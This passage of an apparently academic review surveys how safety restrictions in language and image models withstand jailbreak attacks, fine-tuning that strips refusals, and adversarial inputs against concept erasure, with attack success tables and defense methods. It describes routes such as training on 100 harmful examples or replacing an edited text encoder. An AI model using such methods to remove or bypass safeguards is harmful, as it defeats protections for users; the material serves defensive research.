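Here the model answered 28 percent fewer prompts, down from 47 to 34 in every 100. Attack success on HarmBench was close to zero, so general reluctance to answer cannot explain all of the protection on this model. The follow-up used a different model and only undesirable statements, so it does not show which change reduced the over-refusal.

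Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing harmless ones, while Al Hasan and Biswas's tests showed almost none. One possible reason is that the OR-Bench set contains only borderline prompts, where a more cautious model is most likely to make mistakes. On such prompts, a low attack success rate may be weak evidence that a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

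### Reversing the personality statements

To test whether the content of the statements matters or any training with shifted activations makes a model harder to attack, Le and colleagues reversed the desired answers, so that Llama 3 learned to agree with undesirable traits and disagree with desirable ones. TAP then succeeded 38 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the original model and 6 percent for the normally trained one. AutoDAN and AutoPrompt succeeded slightly more often than on the original model, while GCG's success rate fell from 27 percent to 20. The researchers conclude that the traits themselves produce the protection.

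The follow-up weakens this conclusion. On Qwen3 8B, training with reversed answers, randomly shuffled answers, or statements about irrelevant traits such as an interest in art also reduced the success rate of direct requests to about 5 percent. However, these versions lost much more general ability. At that success rate, the version trained to reject undesirable traits scored at least 19 percent higher than any of them on a short test of general knowledge.

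The choice of statements therefore seems to affect mainly how useful the model remains. Training with unsuitable statements can also lower attack success, perhaps because a damaged model is less able to follow any request, harmful or not. The method might also have worked because a sentence before each statement told the model it could refuse and gave a sample refusal. Merzouk and colleagues removed that sentence and retrained the model. Direct requests then succeeded 4 percent of the time, within the normal variation between runs, so the method did not depend on the sample refusal.

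### Fixed attacks and attacks designed for the defense

The tests so far used attacks that existed before the defenses did. The models' extra training had not included the styles in Egida, but other researchers had already published them, and the companies that built the models may have trained against some of them. GCG adapts its prompts to the model under test, but it uses the same search method for every defense. Developers can keep adjusting a defense until such attacks fail. An attacker can then study the finished defense and look for its weak points, so the test prompts are not a fair sample of the prompts attackers will use.

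In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses, most with reported attack success rates near zero. They attacked each defense with the method they thought most likely to work, set no tight limit on computing, and checked the successes by hand. Attack success rose above 90 percent for most of the defenses. Some of the 12 were filters or protected against hidden instructions in documents, so they were not content restrictions in the model's weights.

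Circuit Breakers trains a model to disrupt its own activations when it begins to produce harmful content. An adaptive attack succeeded against this defense on 100 percent of HarmBench requests. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. In a selected group of tests, the participants together succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time. Success rates from automated attacks can therefore understate a model's vulnerability, even when the attacks adapt to the defense.

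*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared human and automated attacks on defended versions of Llama 3 8B. The human attackers were experienced testers with only black-box access through a chat window. Up to three of them tried each of 240 HarmBench requests, with at most 30 minutes per attempt. A human attack counted as a success only if the tester, a second person and an automated judge all accepted it. The automated attacks succeeded on a request if any of six standard attacks worked, and two of the six had white-box access.

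| Defense | Any of six automated attacks | Human testers |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa (training on model answers) | 68.3% | 87.9% |

The human testers did better than the automated attacks against all three defenses, even though two of those attacks had more access than the testers did. Successful human attacks on the model with latent adversarial training took 17 minutes on average. Li and colleagues warn against a direct comparison because the testers could hold a conversation, while the automated attacks sent a single message. About 92 percent of the successful human attacks needed more than one message. But ordinary chat services also allow conversations, so the human result is closer to what a determined user could achieve.

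Training against attacks has a poor record, but Nasr and colleagues note that it can give real protection when the program searches for new attacks during training. This protection extends only to the kinds of attack it searches for. Latent adversarial training meets this condition for small shifts, up to a size ε, in the activations at certain points in the network. A long conversation may shift the activations by more than ε, or in other parts of the network, and the training gives no guarantee there. This may explain how one defense held up well against GCG but failed on three-quarters of the requests when people attacked it.

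Training on personality statements uses the same kind of internal attack and probably has the same limit. Merzouk and colleagues call their evaluation only partially adaptive because they ran GCG and AutoPrompt directly on the trained models but didn't design an attack against the personality training itself. The near-zero attack success rates therefore apply only to a handful of standard automated attacks. The closest available result for skilled human attackers is their 75.4 percent success rate against a model that had the same type of training with about 75 times as many adversarial examples.

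## Further training: how restrictions are lost and restored

Unlike the attacks in the previous section, further training changes the model's weights. A company that trains a chat model to summarize conversations may weaken its refusals without intending to or noticing.

### Deliberate removal and accidental loss

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, trained the released chat version of each of three open models either on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers or on an ordinary task. They then sent each trained model 330 plainly worded harmful requests and had a classifier judge the answers. The table shows the attack success rates.

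| Further training | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 23.6% | 12.1% |
| School math | 7.6% | 29.4% | 14.5% |
| Database queries | 18.5% | 34.5% | 27.0% |
| Summaries of conversations | 30.9% | 45.2% | 33.9% |
| 100 harmful examples | 95.5% | 98.5% | 98.8% |

Harmful training removed almost all refusals from every model. The ordinary tasks did less damage, but each raised the rate in all three models. The rate also rose in a commercial model, GPT-4.1, from 0 to 12.4 percent after fine-tuning on database queries through OpenAI's service.

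Task scores do not reveal this loss. When Zhang and colleagues mixed the 100 harmful examples into the summarizing data, Llama's summary score was 71.3, the same as without them, but its attack success rate was 99.1 percent instead of 30.9. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) also points out that companies offering fine-tuning as a service will miss the loss if they check only task performance.

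How much safety a model accidentally loses in further training depends heavily on how the training is done. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmless general instructions. Attack success rose from 6.2 to 75.4 percent when the training could change every weight, but was 2.4 percent with LoRA, a common method that trains only a small set of added weights. The full-weight training here was unusually harsh, since it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6 to 55.0 percent. But LoRA protected the model only while the dataset was small. With 5,000 harmless instructions, attack success under LoRA reached 44.8 percent, although the MMLU score was still 65.3 percent.

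Screening the new training data prevents only part of the loss of safety. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes much of that loss to examples whose answers differ greatly from what the safe model would have written. Guo and colleagues trained models on the 100 harmless examples whose effect on the weights least resembled that of harmful training. Attacks on one version of Llama still succeeded 54 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent after training on randomly chosen examples.

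In February 2026, Microsoft reported that very little further training can undo safety in many language models and one image model. TechInformed, a trade publication, put the number of language models at fifteen.

### Restoring refusals with a single example

Zhang and colleagues then trained each weakened model on one safety example, which paired a general question about getting around security checks with a two-sentence refusal. Llama's attack success rate fell to 0 percent, whether harmful training or the summarizing task had weakened it, and its score for summaries stayed at 71.3. The repair worked equally well after training on 1,000 harmful examples. This is a large recovery for one example, although with no failures in 330 requests, the true rate could still be as high as 0.9 percent.

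Guo and colleagues found much the same. Ten safety examples were enough to return Llama and Qwen to 0 percent after the models were trained on 100 harmless instructions, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000.

However, Zhang and colleagues selected the single example from 256 candidates, whose refusals came from Llama 2 7B Chat, a model with extensive safety training. They used a program to find an example that would bring the weakened model's answers to harmful requests close to those of the original safe model, while leaving its answers on the new task unchanged. The choice made a moderate difference. Harmful training had raised the rate in a Llama 2 model to 95.2 percent. Three general examples reduced it to between 0 and 0.3 percent, while examples about specific subjects, such as fraud or malware, left it between 0.6 and 16.4 percent.

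The models' earlier training matters more. Meta, Mistral and Alibaba had already trained these models to refuse, using far more than one example, and each model returned to roughly the level its developer had reached. Mistral 7B started at 23.6 percent and ended at 16.4, while Qwen went from 12.1 to 10.0. If one example could create a restriction by itself, Mistral should have reached 0 percent, as Llama did. Most likely, the fine-tuning had suppressed the earlier safety training without erasing it, and the example made it effective again. Zhang and colleagues did not test the example on a model that had never had safety training.

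They also don't report testing the repaired models on reworded requests or on harmless prompts that look harmful, so some of the recovery may be over-refusal. Training on more safety examples began to lower the models' scores on their new tasks.

This kind of repair suits a company that hosts fine-tuned models or has accidentally weakened its own model. It offers no protection once an attacker has the weights, because the attacker has no reason to repair the model (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *LoX*).

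### Safety updates in a few directions

To explain why one example is enough, Zhang and colleagues examined its gradient, the set of small weight changes that would make the refusal more probable. For each table of weights in the model, a program can split the gradient into separate directions and rank them by strength. If σ₁ is the strength of the strongest direction, σ₂ that of the next, and so on up to σᵣ, the share of the gradient in the top k directions is:

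share(k) = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²)

In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 20 directions held 92 percent of the gradient, out of thousands of possible directions.

This number is weaker evidence than it seems. The gradient for a table of weights is a sum with one term per token, so it cannot have more directions than the example has tokens. A short question with a short refusal has only a few dozen tokens, and any text of that length would give a gradient with few directions, whether or not it concerned safety.

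Two other results support the explanation better. When the researchers changed a damaged model only along the 20 strongest directions, its refusals returned to their earlier level. In Llama, the single example's directions also overlapped with those of the whole candidate set by 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. Different refusals therefore seem to change the weights in much the same way, which would explain why a tenth example adds so little to the first. Zhang and colleagues also state that these directions are nearly opposite to those of harmful training, but they don't report the angle between them.

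If safety depends on few directions, a little training on a small set of safety examples can strengthen it, but a little training on other data can also undo it. This fits the earlier suggestion that a restriction may take few bits to remove if it took few to add.

### Safety in the first words of an answer

In 2024, Qi and colleagues proposed that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A model usually continues as it began, refusing after an apology and helping after a helpful opening, so safety training can achieve most of its effect by changing the opening. Ordinary fine-tuning examples nearly always begin by answering the question, so training on them would shift the probabilities of those first tokens back toward answering.

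The same paper introduced a training method that limits how much fine-tuning can change the first tokens of a model's responses. In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, this limit prevented most of the safety loss from training Llama 2 7B Chat on database queries. The attack success rate was 15.4 percent after ordinary training and 3.3 percent with the limit.

Guo and colleagues tested the idea by making models that had lost their refusals begin every answer with an apology, without changing any weights. In a Llama model with 10,000 added safety examples, attack success fell from 59.6 to 2.1 percent. In one with only 256 added examples, it fell from 85.7 to 34.9 percent. The opening therefore explains nearly all of the loss in the first model but only about three-fifths of it in the second. A small safety set may leave the rest of the answer less protected, though a single pair of models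 is weak evidence for that.

Shallow training is not the whole reason restrictions are lost, because a model taught to refuse at any point in an answer can lose its refusals about as easily as one with shallow training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports a test of a Gemma 2 9B model trained to refuse in this way. The model at first refused 90 percent of the time, even with the first 100 tokens of a harmful answer already in place, but after 50 steps of training on harmless instructions it refused only 10 percent of the time.

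In the same test, a separate detector could still recognize harmful requests from the model's internal activations. Guo and colleagues likewise found that the internal signal for refusing remained after the retraining, but the signal for complying became stronger. They conclude that harmless fine-tuning breaks the link between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it, and that this happens in the last layers of the network. In those layers, refusals became 11.2 times as sensitive to small weight changes in one component, while answers to science questions became 1.2 times as sensitive.

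Guo and colleagues also copied the final layer's activations from the safe model into the retrained one, which restored 96.9 percent of its original preference for refusing. This result adds little, because the first token depends almost directly on those activations, so copying them would transfer nearly any difference between two models.

### Drift back toward pretraining

The second explanation concerns the amount of data behind each behavior. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that a model's behavior is elastic, meaning that further training tends to return it to what it learned in pretraining. They treat training as data compression, since a model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits. They then ask how a small amount of new data affects the model's fit to the pretraining data and to the much smaller safety data. Up to a constant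 factor, their theorem gives:

loss of fit to safety data = k × loss of fit to pretraining data

Here k is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the safety data. For a model trained on 2 trillion tokens of general text and 2 million tokens of safety examples, k is a million. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the weaker spring, which stands for the safety data, stretches much further.

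The theorem assumes that a model is trained on all the data together, whereas developers train on pretraining data, safety data and new data one after another. It also assumes that each dataset follows a particular statistical pattern, an assumption Ji and colleagues name as the main limitation of their theory.

In their main safety experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but they lost their safety faster and ended up less safe than the others. The decline slowed after the initial drop, as the researchers would expect of a model already close to its pretrained behavior. The initial drop was also faster in larger models and those with more pretraining. These results are average scores from an automated scoring model, so they do not show how often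 the models gave harmful answers.

A second experiment tested whether a model is easier to move back toward an earlier stage of its training than forward to a later one. Training loss was lower in the backward direction in every comparison. On the safety data, however, the difference was under 3 percent in six of nine comparisons, and Ji and colleagues give no margin of error for it.

The theorem and the main experiment also seem to conflict. If a larger dataset affects the model more durably, training on 10,000 safe answers should be harder to undo than training on 1,000, but Ji and colleagues observed the opposite. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* explains this by saying that more safety training moves the model further from its pretrained state, which strengthens the pull back toward that state. That may be true, but it is a different claim from the one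 about dataset size.

### Whether more safety data lasts longer

Other experiments contradict the finding that models lose their restrictions faster after more safety training. Perin and colleagues trained versions of Llama 2 7B on between 22,500 and 65,600 human preferences, then fine-tuned each on school math. After that, the version trained on 22,500 preferences answered 33 of 100 harmful requests, while the version trained on 65,600 answered 15 (11 in another part of the paper).

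Both experiments used more than a small amount of feedback. Guo and colleagues came closer to that when they trained the released chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on either 256 or 10,000 refusals. Both sets of refusals reduced attack success to 0 percent. The researchers then trained every model on 100 harmless examples from either Alpaca or Dolly, two general collections, updating all the weights. The table shows attack success after this second round of training.

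| Model and new training data | No added refusals | 256 added | 10,000 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Alpaca | 75.4% | 85.7% | 59.6% |
| Llama, Dolly | 66.9% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 63.6% | 72.4% | 67.5% |
| Qwen, Dolly | 73.6% | 79.6% | 67.8% |

The effect of 10,000 refusals lasted better than that of 256 in all four comparisons, though neither lasted well. The 256 refusals had looked like a complete success before the new training, but afterwards the models given them did worse than models with no added refusals. Some of these differences are small, and each figure is an average of two runs. Another set of runs on Llama with Alpaca gave 83.0 and 63.4 percent instead of 85.7 and 59.6. The gap between 256 and 10,000 refusals is convincing for that pair and less certain for the others.

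The findings may disagree because Ji and colleagues retrained their models on unsafe answers, while the other two groups used harmless data. A larger safety set might slow accidental loss but do nothing against deliberate removal. The experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this.

The method of safety training seems to matter less. Guo and colleagues also trained a Llama model on preferences instead of example refusals, and the success rate of attacks on it still rose from 0 to 67 percent after further training on 100 harmless examples.

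None of these experiments measures how long a restriction lasts in a model whose only safety training was a few hundred examples. The models given 256 refusals also had their developers' earlier training, and they still lost most of their protection. A restriction built on 256 examples alone would probably last no longer under the same treatment.

### Protecting a restriction during later training

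A company that controls the later training can mix safety examples into it. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, asked which examples work best. They added 50 to 1,000 examples from Bianchi and colleagues' collection to 20,000 general instructions and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the mixture.

They sorted the safety examples into four types by whether the request was harmful and whether the answer refused it. In a trial with 50 examples of each type, refusals of harmful requests worked best. The collection also contains harmless requests and answers that comply safely, so weaker examples take up part of a random sample. Their most reliable method, behavior-aware sampling, takes only refusals of harmful requests and draws them evenly from different categories of harm. The table shows success rates on requests that other researchers had strengthened with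 known attacks.

| Safety examples added | Random choice | Refusals spread over categories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Without safety examples, the rate was about 58 percent. Careful selection helped most at 100 to 150 examples, and 150 selected examples did about as well as 200 random ones would have. At 500, the advantage was within the normal variation between runs. Over-refusal rose with the number of examples, as it had in the earlier experiments with this collection.

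Pham and colleagues present the method as a way to preserve existing safety, but they don't describe their Llama 2 model as a chat version. If it was the pretrained version, the table mostly shows how many examples it takes to create a restriction. Their tests on other models allow a rough comparison between creating a restriction and preserving one. After training with 50 random safety examples each, the pretrained Llama 3 averaged 2.09 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 4, and the chat version averaged 1.28. Earlier safety training seems to make the examples more effective.

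Perin and colleagues compared mixing with a defense that acts before anyone else receives the model. Their method, LoX, calculates how safety training changed the weights, finds the few strongest directions of that change, and increases the change along them:

new weights = original weights + ΔW + α × (part of ΔW in the top k directions)

Here ΔW is the change made by safety training. The method uses k = 6 and α = 1.25, and needs no further training or data. The table shows attack success after further training of a model that had learned from 65,600 preferences.

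| Further training | No defense | LoX | Safety examples mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| School math | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 32% | 9% | 4% |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 52% | 7% | 0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% | 57% |

Mixing in safety examples worked best against accidental loss. It did little against the harmful examples, though the researchers added only three safety examples in that test. Zhang and colleagues' single example was far more effective, probably in part because they trained on it alone and after the harmful examples. An attacker would also leave the safety examples out. LoX is more useful against an attacker because it is already in the weights when the attacker gets them. Its success also supports the idea that safety depends on a few directions, since strengthening six of them made a large difference.

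### Image models after harmless fine-tuning

People often fine-tune image models to draw a particular person, pet or style. In *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether restrictions in the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4 survive such fine-tuning. They started with models that other researchers had trained not to produce sexual images, using several methods of concept erasure. They then trained each model for 200 steps on one of two harmless image collections, DreamBench++ and DiffusionDB. An automated detector measured how often the models produced nudity from prompts that tend to elicit it.

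| Method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% |
| SafeGen | 12.0% | 31.5% | 33.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% |
| LCFDSD-NG | 7.9% | 22.4% | 24.7% |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% |

The unrestricted model produced nudity 36.0 percent of the time, so SafeGen lost nearly all of its effect. AdvUnlearn, initially the strongest of the older methods, lost most of its effect after fine-tuning on one harmless dataset but much less after fine-tuning on the other. A low rate before fine-tuning is therefore a poor predictor of the rate afterwards, and testing with only one harmless dataset can be misleading.

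ResAlign, the researchers' own method, includes simulated fine-tuning in the training of the restriction. It minimizes:

L(θ) + α R(θ) + β [L(θ_FT) − L(θ)]

Here θ stands for the current weights and θ_FT for the weights after a short simulated round of fine-tuning. L is high when the model can produce the unwanted pictures, and R is high when its other pictures have changed. The last term penalizes any unwanted ability that the simulated fine-tuning brings back. The constants α and β set how much each goal counts.

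To use this formula directly, a program would have to trace the effect of every weight through every simulated step, which takes too much memory. Li and colleagues instead treat the fine-tuned weights as a compromise between fitting the new pictures and staying close to the starting weights. This lets the program estimate the effect from the final weights alone. The whole procedure takes about an hour on one graphics processor.

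Most of the benefit came from varying the simulations. Without any simulated fine-tuning, the model produced nudity 22.7 percent of the time after training on DreamBench++. Simulating fine-tuning in one fixed way reduced this to 18.3 percent. Varying the pictures reduced it to 3.2 percent, and also varying the training settings reduced it to 1.9 percent. As with latent adversarial training for language models, a restriction lasts better when its training includes the kind of change the model will later undergo. ResAlign also kept the rate at or below 0.5 percent under two fine-tuning methods that the simulations had not included. Picture quality fell slightly, with an FID of 18.2 compared with 16.9 for the original model.

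Deliberate removal is harder to prevent. When unsafe pictures made up 20 percent or more of the new training data, most of the older methods came close to the unrestricted model's rate. ResAlign's rate stayed much lower, but it also rose with the share of unsafe pictures. Li and colleagues think complete resistance is difficult and perhaps impossible. Their reason is that an attacker can teach the forbidden content as if it were a new subject, and diffusion models learn new subjects from very few pictures.

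None of the restrictions in this comparison came from a few hundred human judgments; ResAlign, for example, learns from a set of unsafe pictures with matching prompts. So the results do not show how long a restriction like HERO's, taught in about five minutes, would last. It may fade, though, because HERO's training does not simulate later fine-tuning. The older erasure methods also lack this simulation, and they lost much of their effect within 200 steps of fine-tuning on harmless pictures.

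## Concept erasure in image models under red-teaming

Concept erasure takes no human labels. The developer names the concept, sometimes adding a harmless replacement or some example pictures, and the image model provides most of the training signal. Fine-tuning on harmless pictures brought back much of the nudity that ESD, AdvUnlearn and other erasure methods had suppressed. An attacker who doesn't change the weights has to find an input that still produces the erased concept.

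### Training a model away from a word

Gandikota and colleagues introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) in 2023, and most later papers use it as a point of comparison. It starts with two copies of the image model and trains only one of them. For a half-finished picture x at step t, the frozen copy estimates the noise with an empty prompt, ε(x,t), and again with the concept's name c as the prompt, ε(x,c,t). The difference is the direction in which the name pulls the picture. ESD trains the other copy to give the following answer when it receives the name, as Kusumba, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *EraseFlow*, explain:

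target = ε(x,t) − η[ε(x,c,t) − ε(x,t)]

The positive number η sets how far the answer moves away from the concept. For example, if the estimate for one number in the picture is 0.2 with the empty prompt and 0.5 with the concept's name, the target at η = 1 is −0.1.

When Stable Diffusion generates a picture, it normally amplifies the pull of the prompt by a factor s, often 7.5:

estimate used = ε(x,t) + s[ε(x,c,t) − ε(x,t)]

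If ESD training succeeds perfectly at η = 1, the term in brackets changes sign. Including the concept's name in the prompt then pushes the picture away from the concept as strongly as it used to pull the picture toward it. With an empty prompt, the term is zero both before and after training, so the model behaves as it did before, apart from side effects of the training.

### Editing the link between text and picture

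Other methods change only the layers that connect text to the picture. The model's text encoder turns each word into a list of numbers called an embedding. In the cross-attention layers, tables of weights W convert the embedding p into signals that each region of the picture can use. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes these tables so that the erased word gives the signals of a replacement, such as "tool" for "weapon". In simplified form, it minimizes:

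‖W p_erased − W₀ p_replacement‖² + Σ ‖W p_keep − W₀ p_keep‖²

Here W₀ is the original table, and the sum covers words whose meaning should stay the same. A program can calculate the best W directly, without training. Kusumba and colleagues timed UCE at about 5 seconds and ESD at 45 minutes.

EraseFlow, their own method, trains on the whole series of denoising steps. It makes the series for a forbidden prompt match what the original model does for a safe one, such as "fully dressed person" for "nudity". The researchers prove that if the training loss reaches zero, then for the forbidden prompt c and the safe prompt c*:

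p_new(picture | c) = p_original(picture | c*)

They conclude that the concept is "completely erased", but the equation covers only the prompt c. In their own tests, adversarial prompts still produced nudity 34 percent of the time.

### Prompts, learned embeddings and starting noise

*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether erasure also works for inputs other than plain text. The researchers used ESD, UCE and Receler (which trains against adversarial prompts) on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The ten concepts were airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. For ordinary prompts, they generated 150 images for each concept and used an automated detector to check whether it appeared. The unerased model drew the concept 96.1 percent of the time.

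Two of the inputs come from common ways of using image models. People who want pictures of their own dog can have a program learn an embedding for it from their photographs, without changing the model. Image editors often convert an existing picture back into starting noise from which the model can recreate it. Weng and colleagues applied both techniques to pictures of the erased objects, using an empty prompt with the starting noise. The table shows how often the object reappeared.

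| Input | Calculated on | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | – | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompt | – | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned embedding | Original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Learned embedding | Erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Starting noise | Original model | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Starting noise | Erased model | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

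Receler's training protected it against adversarial prompts, but not against starting noise or embeddings learned on the erased model. Small random changes to the reference pictures made embeddings from the original model more effective against ESD and UCE, raising the rates to 74.0 percent and 54.2 percent respectively, but barely changed Receler's rate.

Even the results for ordinary prompts are weaker than the averages suggest. Receler left dogs in 2 percent of pictures but automobiles in 51 percent. The researchers suggest that automobiles are hard to erase because they vary so much. The model may also have drawn other vehicles instead, which the detector counted as automobiles.

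The rows marked "erased model" require white-box access. Weng and colleagues label the "original model" rows black-box because the attacker needs only the public Stable Diffusion model, not the erased model's weights. But the attacker must still pass an embedding or starting noise to the erased model, and a service with only a text box accepts neither. The results therefore matter most for downloaded models and for services that offer personalization or image editing.

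### Why erasure fails on other inputs

ESD retrains how the model responds to a concept's name, and UCE edits the signals that particular words produce. A learned embedding matches no word used in the training, so it can still lead the model to draw the erased concept. An attack through the starting noise, with an empty prompt, doesn't use the concept's name at all.

The M-ErasureBench results fit this explanation. When the prompt named the object, the object reappeared from the starting noise less often than with an empty prompt, though still more than half the time for noise calculated on the erased model. The name seems to activate the erasure. UCE's results were also nearly the same whether the noise came from the original or the erased model. UCE edits only the link to the text, so with an empty prompt the two models should be almost the same.

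HERO, which fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with about 500 human judgments, also learned from pictures made with a text prompt, and its safety test used only text prompts. HERO may therefore have the same weakness.

Weng and colleagues propose a fix at one step of generation, where a program finds the part of the half-finished picture that corresponds to the erased object and replaces it with fresh noise. When the starting noise was calculated on the erased model, this reduced the rate from 92.9 to 35.1 percent for ESD, from 94.9 to 54.4 for UCE and from 94.4 to 42.2 for Receler. Like guidance, this fix offers reliable protection only on a hosted service.

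### Training against attacks

Receler, AdvUnlearn, STEREO and similar methods alternate between attack and erasure. They search for an input that makes the model produce the erased concept again, then change the weights so that this input no longer works. The approach resembles latent adversarial training for language models and depends just as much on how good the search is.

In *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025) examined why this training tends to be either slow or incomplete. The search has to average over many noise levels and random noise patterns to judge how well an input brings back the concept. AdvUnlearn saves computation by drawing one new sample at each search step, and another method, R.A.C.E., uses a single sample for the whole search. They ran ten-step searches on three partly erased models and measured how closely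 the resulting images matched a description of the concept. The average score was 26.2 with 100 samples, 25.0 with ten and 23.8 with one.

A search that uses little compute therefore finds inputs that represent the concept less well, and the model learns to resist a weaker attack. Yin and colleagues added a term that keeps the input close in meaning to the concept's name, which raised the one-sample score to 24.7. Their full method takes four minutes. The similarity scores support their explanation but don't measure how much more often attacks succeed on a model trained with the low-compute search.

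Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AEGIS* that using ESD to erase "nudity" changed the model's response to "naked" a lot but changed its response to "sexual" and "erotic" little. Their method, AEGIS, searches for an embedding near the center of these related meanings and uses it to set the direction of the erasure. Adding this step to ESD reduced the success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk, a white-box prompt attack, from 76 to 26 percent.

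AEGIS also limits how far the weights move. Let g be the gradient of the erasure loss and d the difference between the current and original weights. When the next step would move the weights further from the original, the program replaces g with:

g − ω (g · d / ‖d‖²) d

At ω = 1, this removes the entire component of the step that points directly away from the original weights, and at smaller values it removes only part of it. The method doesn't need a set of harmless images to preserve the model's other abilities.

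The table shows results for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk are white-box attacks and Ring-A-Bell is black-box. A lower FID is better.

| Method | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 83.1% | 16.7 |
| ESD | 87.9% | 73.2% | 69.7% | 18.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 80.1% | 64.8% | 59.9% | 19.3 |
| Receler | 65.5% | 64.8% | 20.4% | 17.3 |
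| STEREO | 45.8% | 14.1% | 7.0% | 18.3 |
| SalUn | 19.9% | 11.3% | 7.0% | 33.6 |
| AEGIS | 12.1% | 8.5% | 3.5% | 17.4 |

SalUn, which retrains the weights most relevant to the concept, resists attacks nearly as well as AEGIS but doubles the FID, which AEGIS raises by less than one point. The best methods differ little in attack success. The UnlearnDiffAtk percentages are consistent with a set of 142 prompts, so AEGIS and SalUn differ by only four prompts on that attack.

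The comparison puts AdvUnlearn at a disadvantage because it normally edits the text encoder, but Li and colleagues applied it to the denoising network so that all methods changed the same part. When Kusumba and colleagues tested the usual version, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 17 percent of the time. A hosted service can benefit from that version, but someone with the model's files can replace the edited text encoder with the public original.

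Concept erasure can resist attacks without training against them. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 34 percent of the time against EraseFlow, which does no such training and takes about three minutes. It succeeded 51 percent of the time against R.A.C.E., which trains against attacks and took almost four hours. Combining EraseFlow with AdvUnlearn reduced the attack's success rate to 1.4 percent, but training took about 24 hours and the FID rose from 18.9 to 22.2.

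### Damage to other concepts

A model can have a good FID despite damage to individual concepts, because FID summarizes thousands of pictures on many subjects. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) tested whether a classifier could still recognize other concepts in the model's pictures after an erasure. The classifier recognized them in 75.0 percent of pictures after UCE but only 52.8 percent after STEREO. But in the AEGIS comparison, STEREO increases FID only modestly. The two papers erased different concepts, but the contrast is large enough to make FID alone a poor measure of side effects.

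Erasing a concept from an image model is likely to do the most damage to pictures of closely related concepts. In *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) give the example that erasing Barack Obama can spoil pictures of Will Smith. They consider this problem unsolved, even for methods that preserve pictures of general subjects well. One cause is that a concept and its replacement can be far apart in the model's representations, so linking them takes large changes to the weights.

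The method stops pushing a concept's representation away from the original once the two are different enough. It also keeps a set share of the concept's similarity to a general category, such as "person" for a celebrity. The tests for side effects use 50 other celebrities or 50 other artistic styles that are not used during training.

The choice of replacement concept matters too. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, found that mapping every erased concept to the same neutral target ignores the effect on other concepts. Choosing a target for each erased concept preserved the other concepts better.

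Erasure can also spoil other parts of the same picture. Kusumba and colleagues tried to remove the Nike logo from shoes, the Coca-Cola logo from bottles and the wings from a Pegasus. ESD scored 94 out of 100 for removing these details, compared with about 83 for EraseFlow. But on a measure that also counts whether the rest of the picture stayed intact, ESD scored 59 and EraseFlow 76.

### Removed or only blocked

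Lu and colleagues describe two ways erasure might work. The model may avoid the concept when it receives the usual prompt but still be able to draw it, or it may have lost much of the ability to draw it. Either could produce a picture without the concept, so the researchers tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with several kinds of input. The table shows how often a classifier recognized the erased concept.

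| Method | Ordinary prompt | Learned embedding | Picture begun by the original model | Extra noise during generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% |
| ESD, denoising network | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% |
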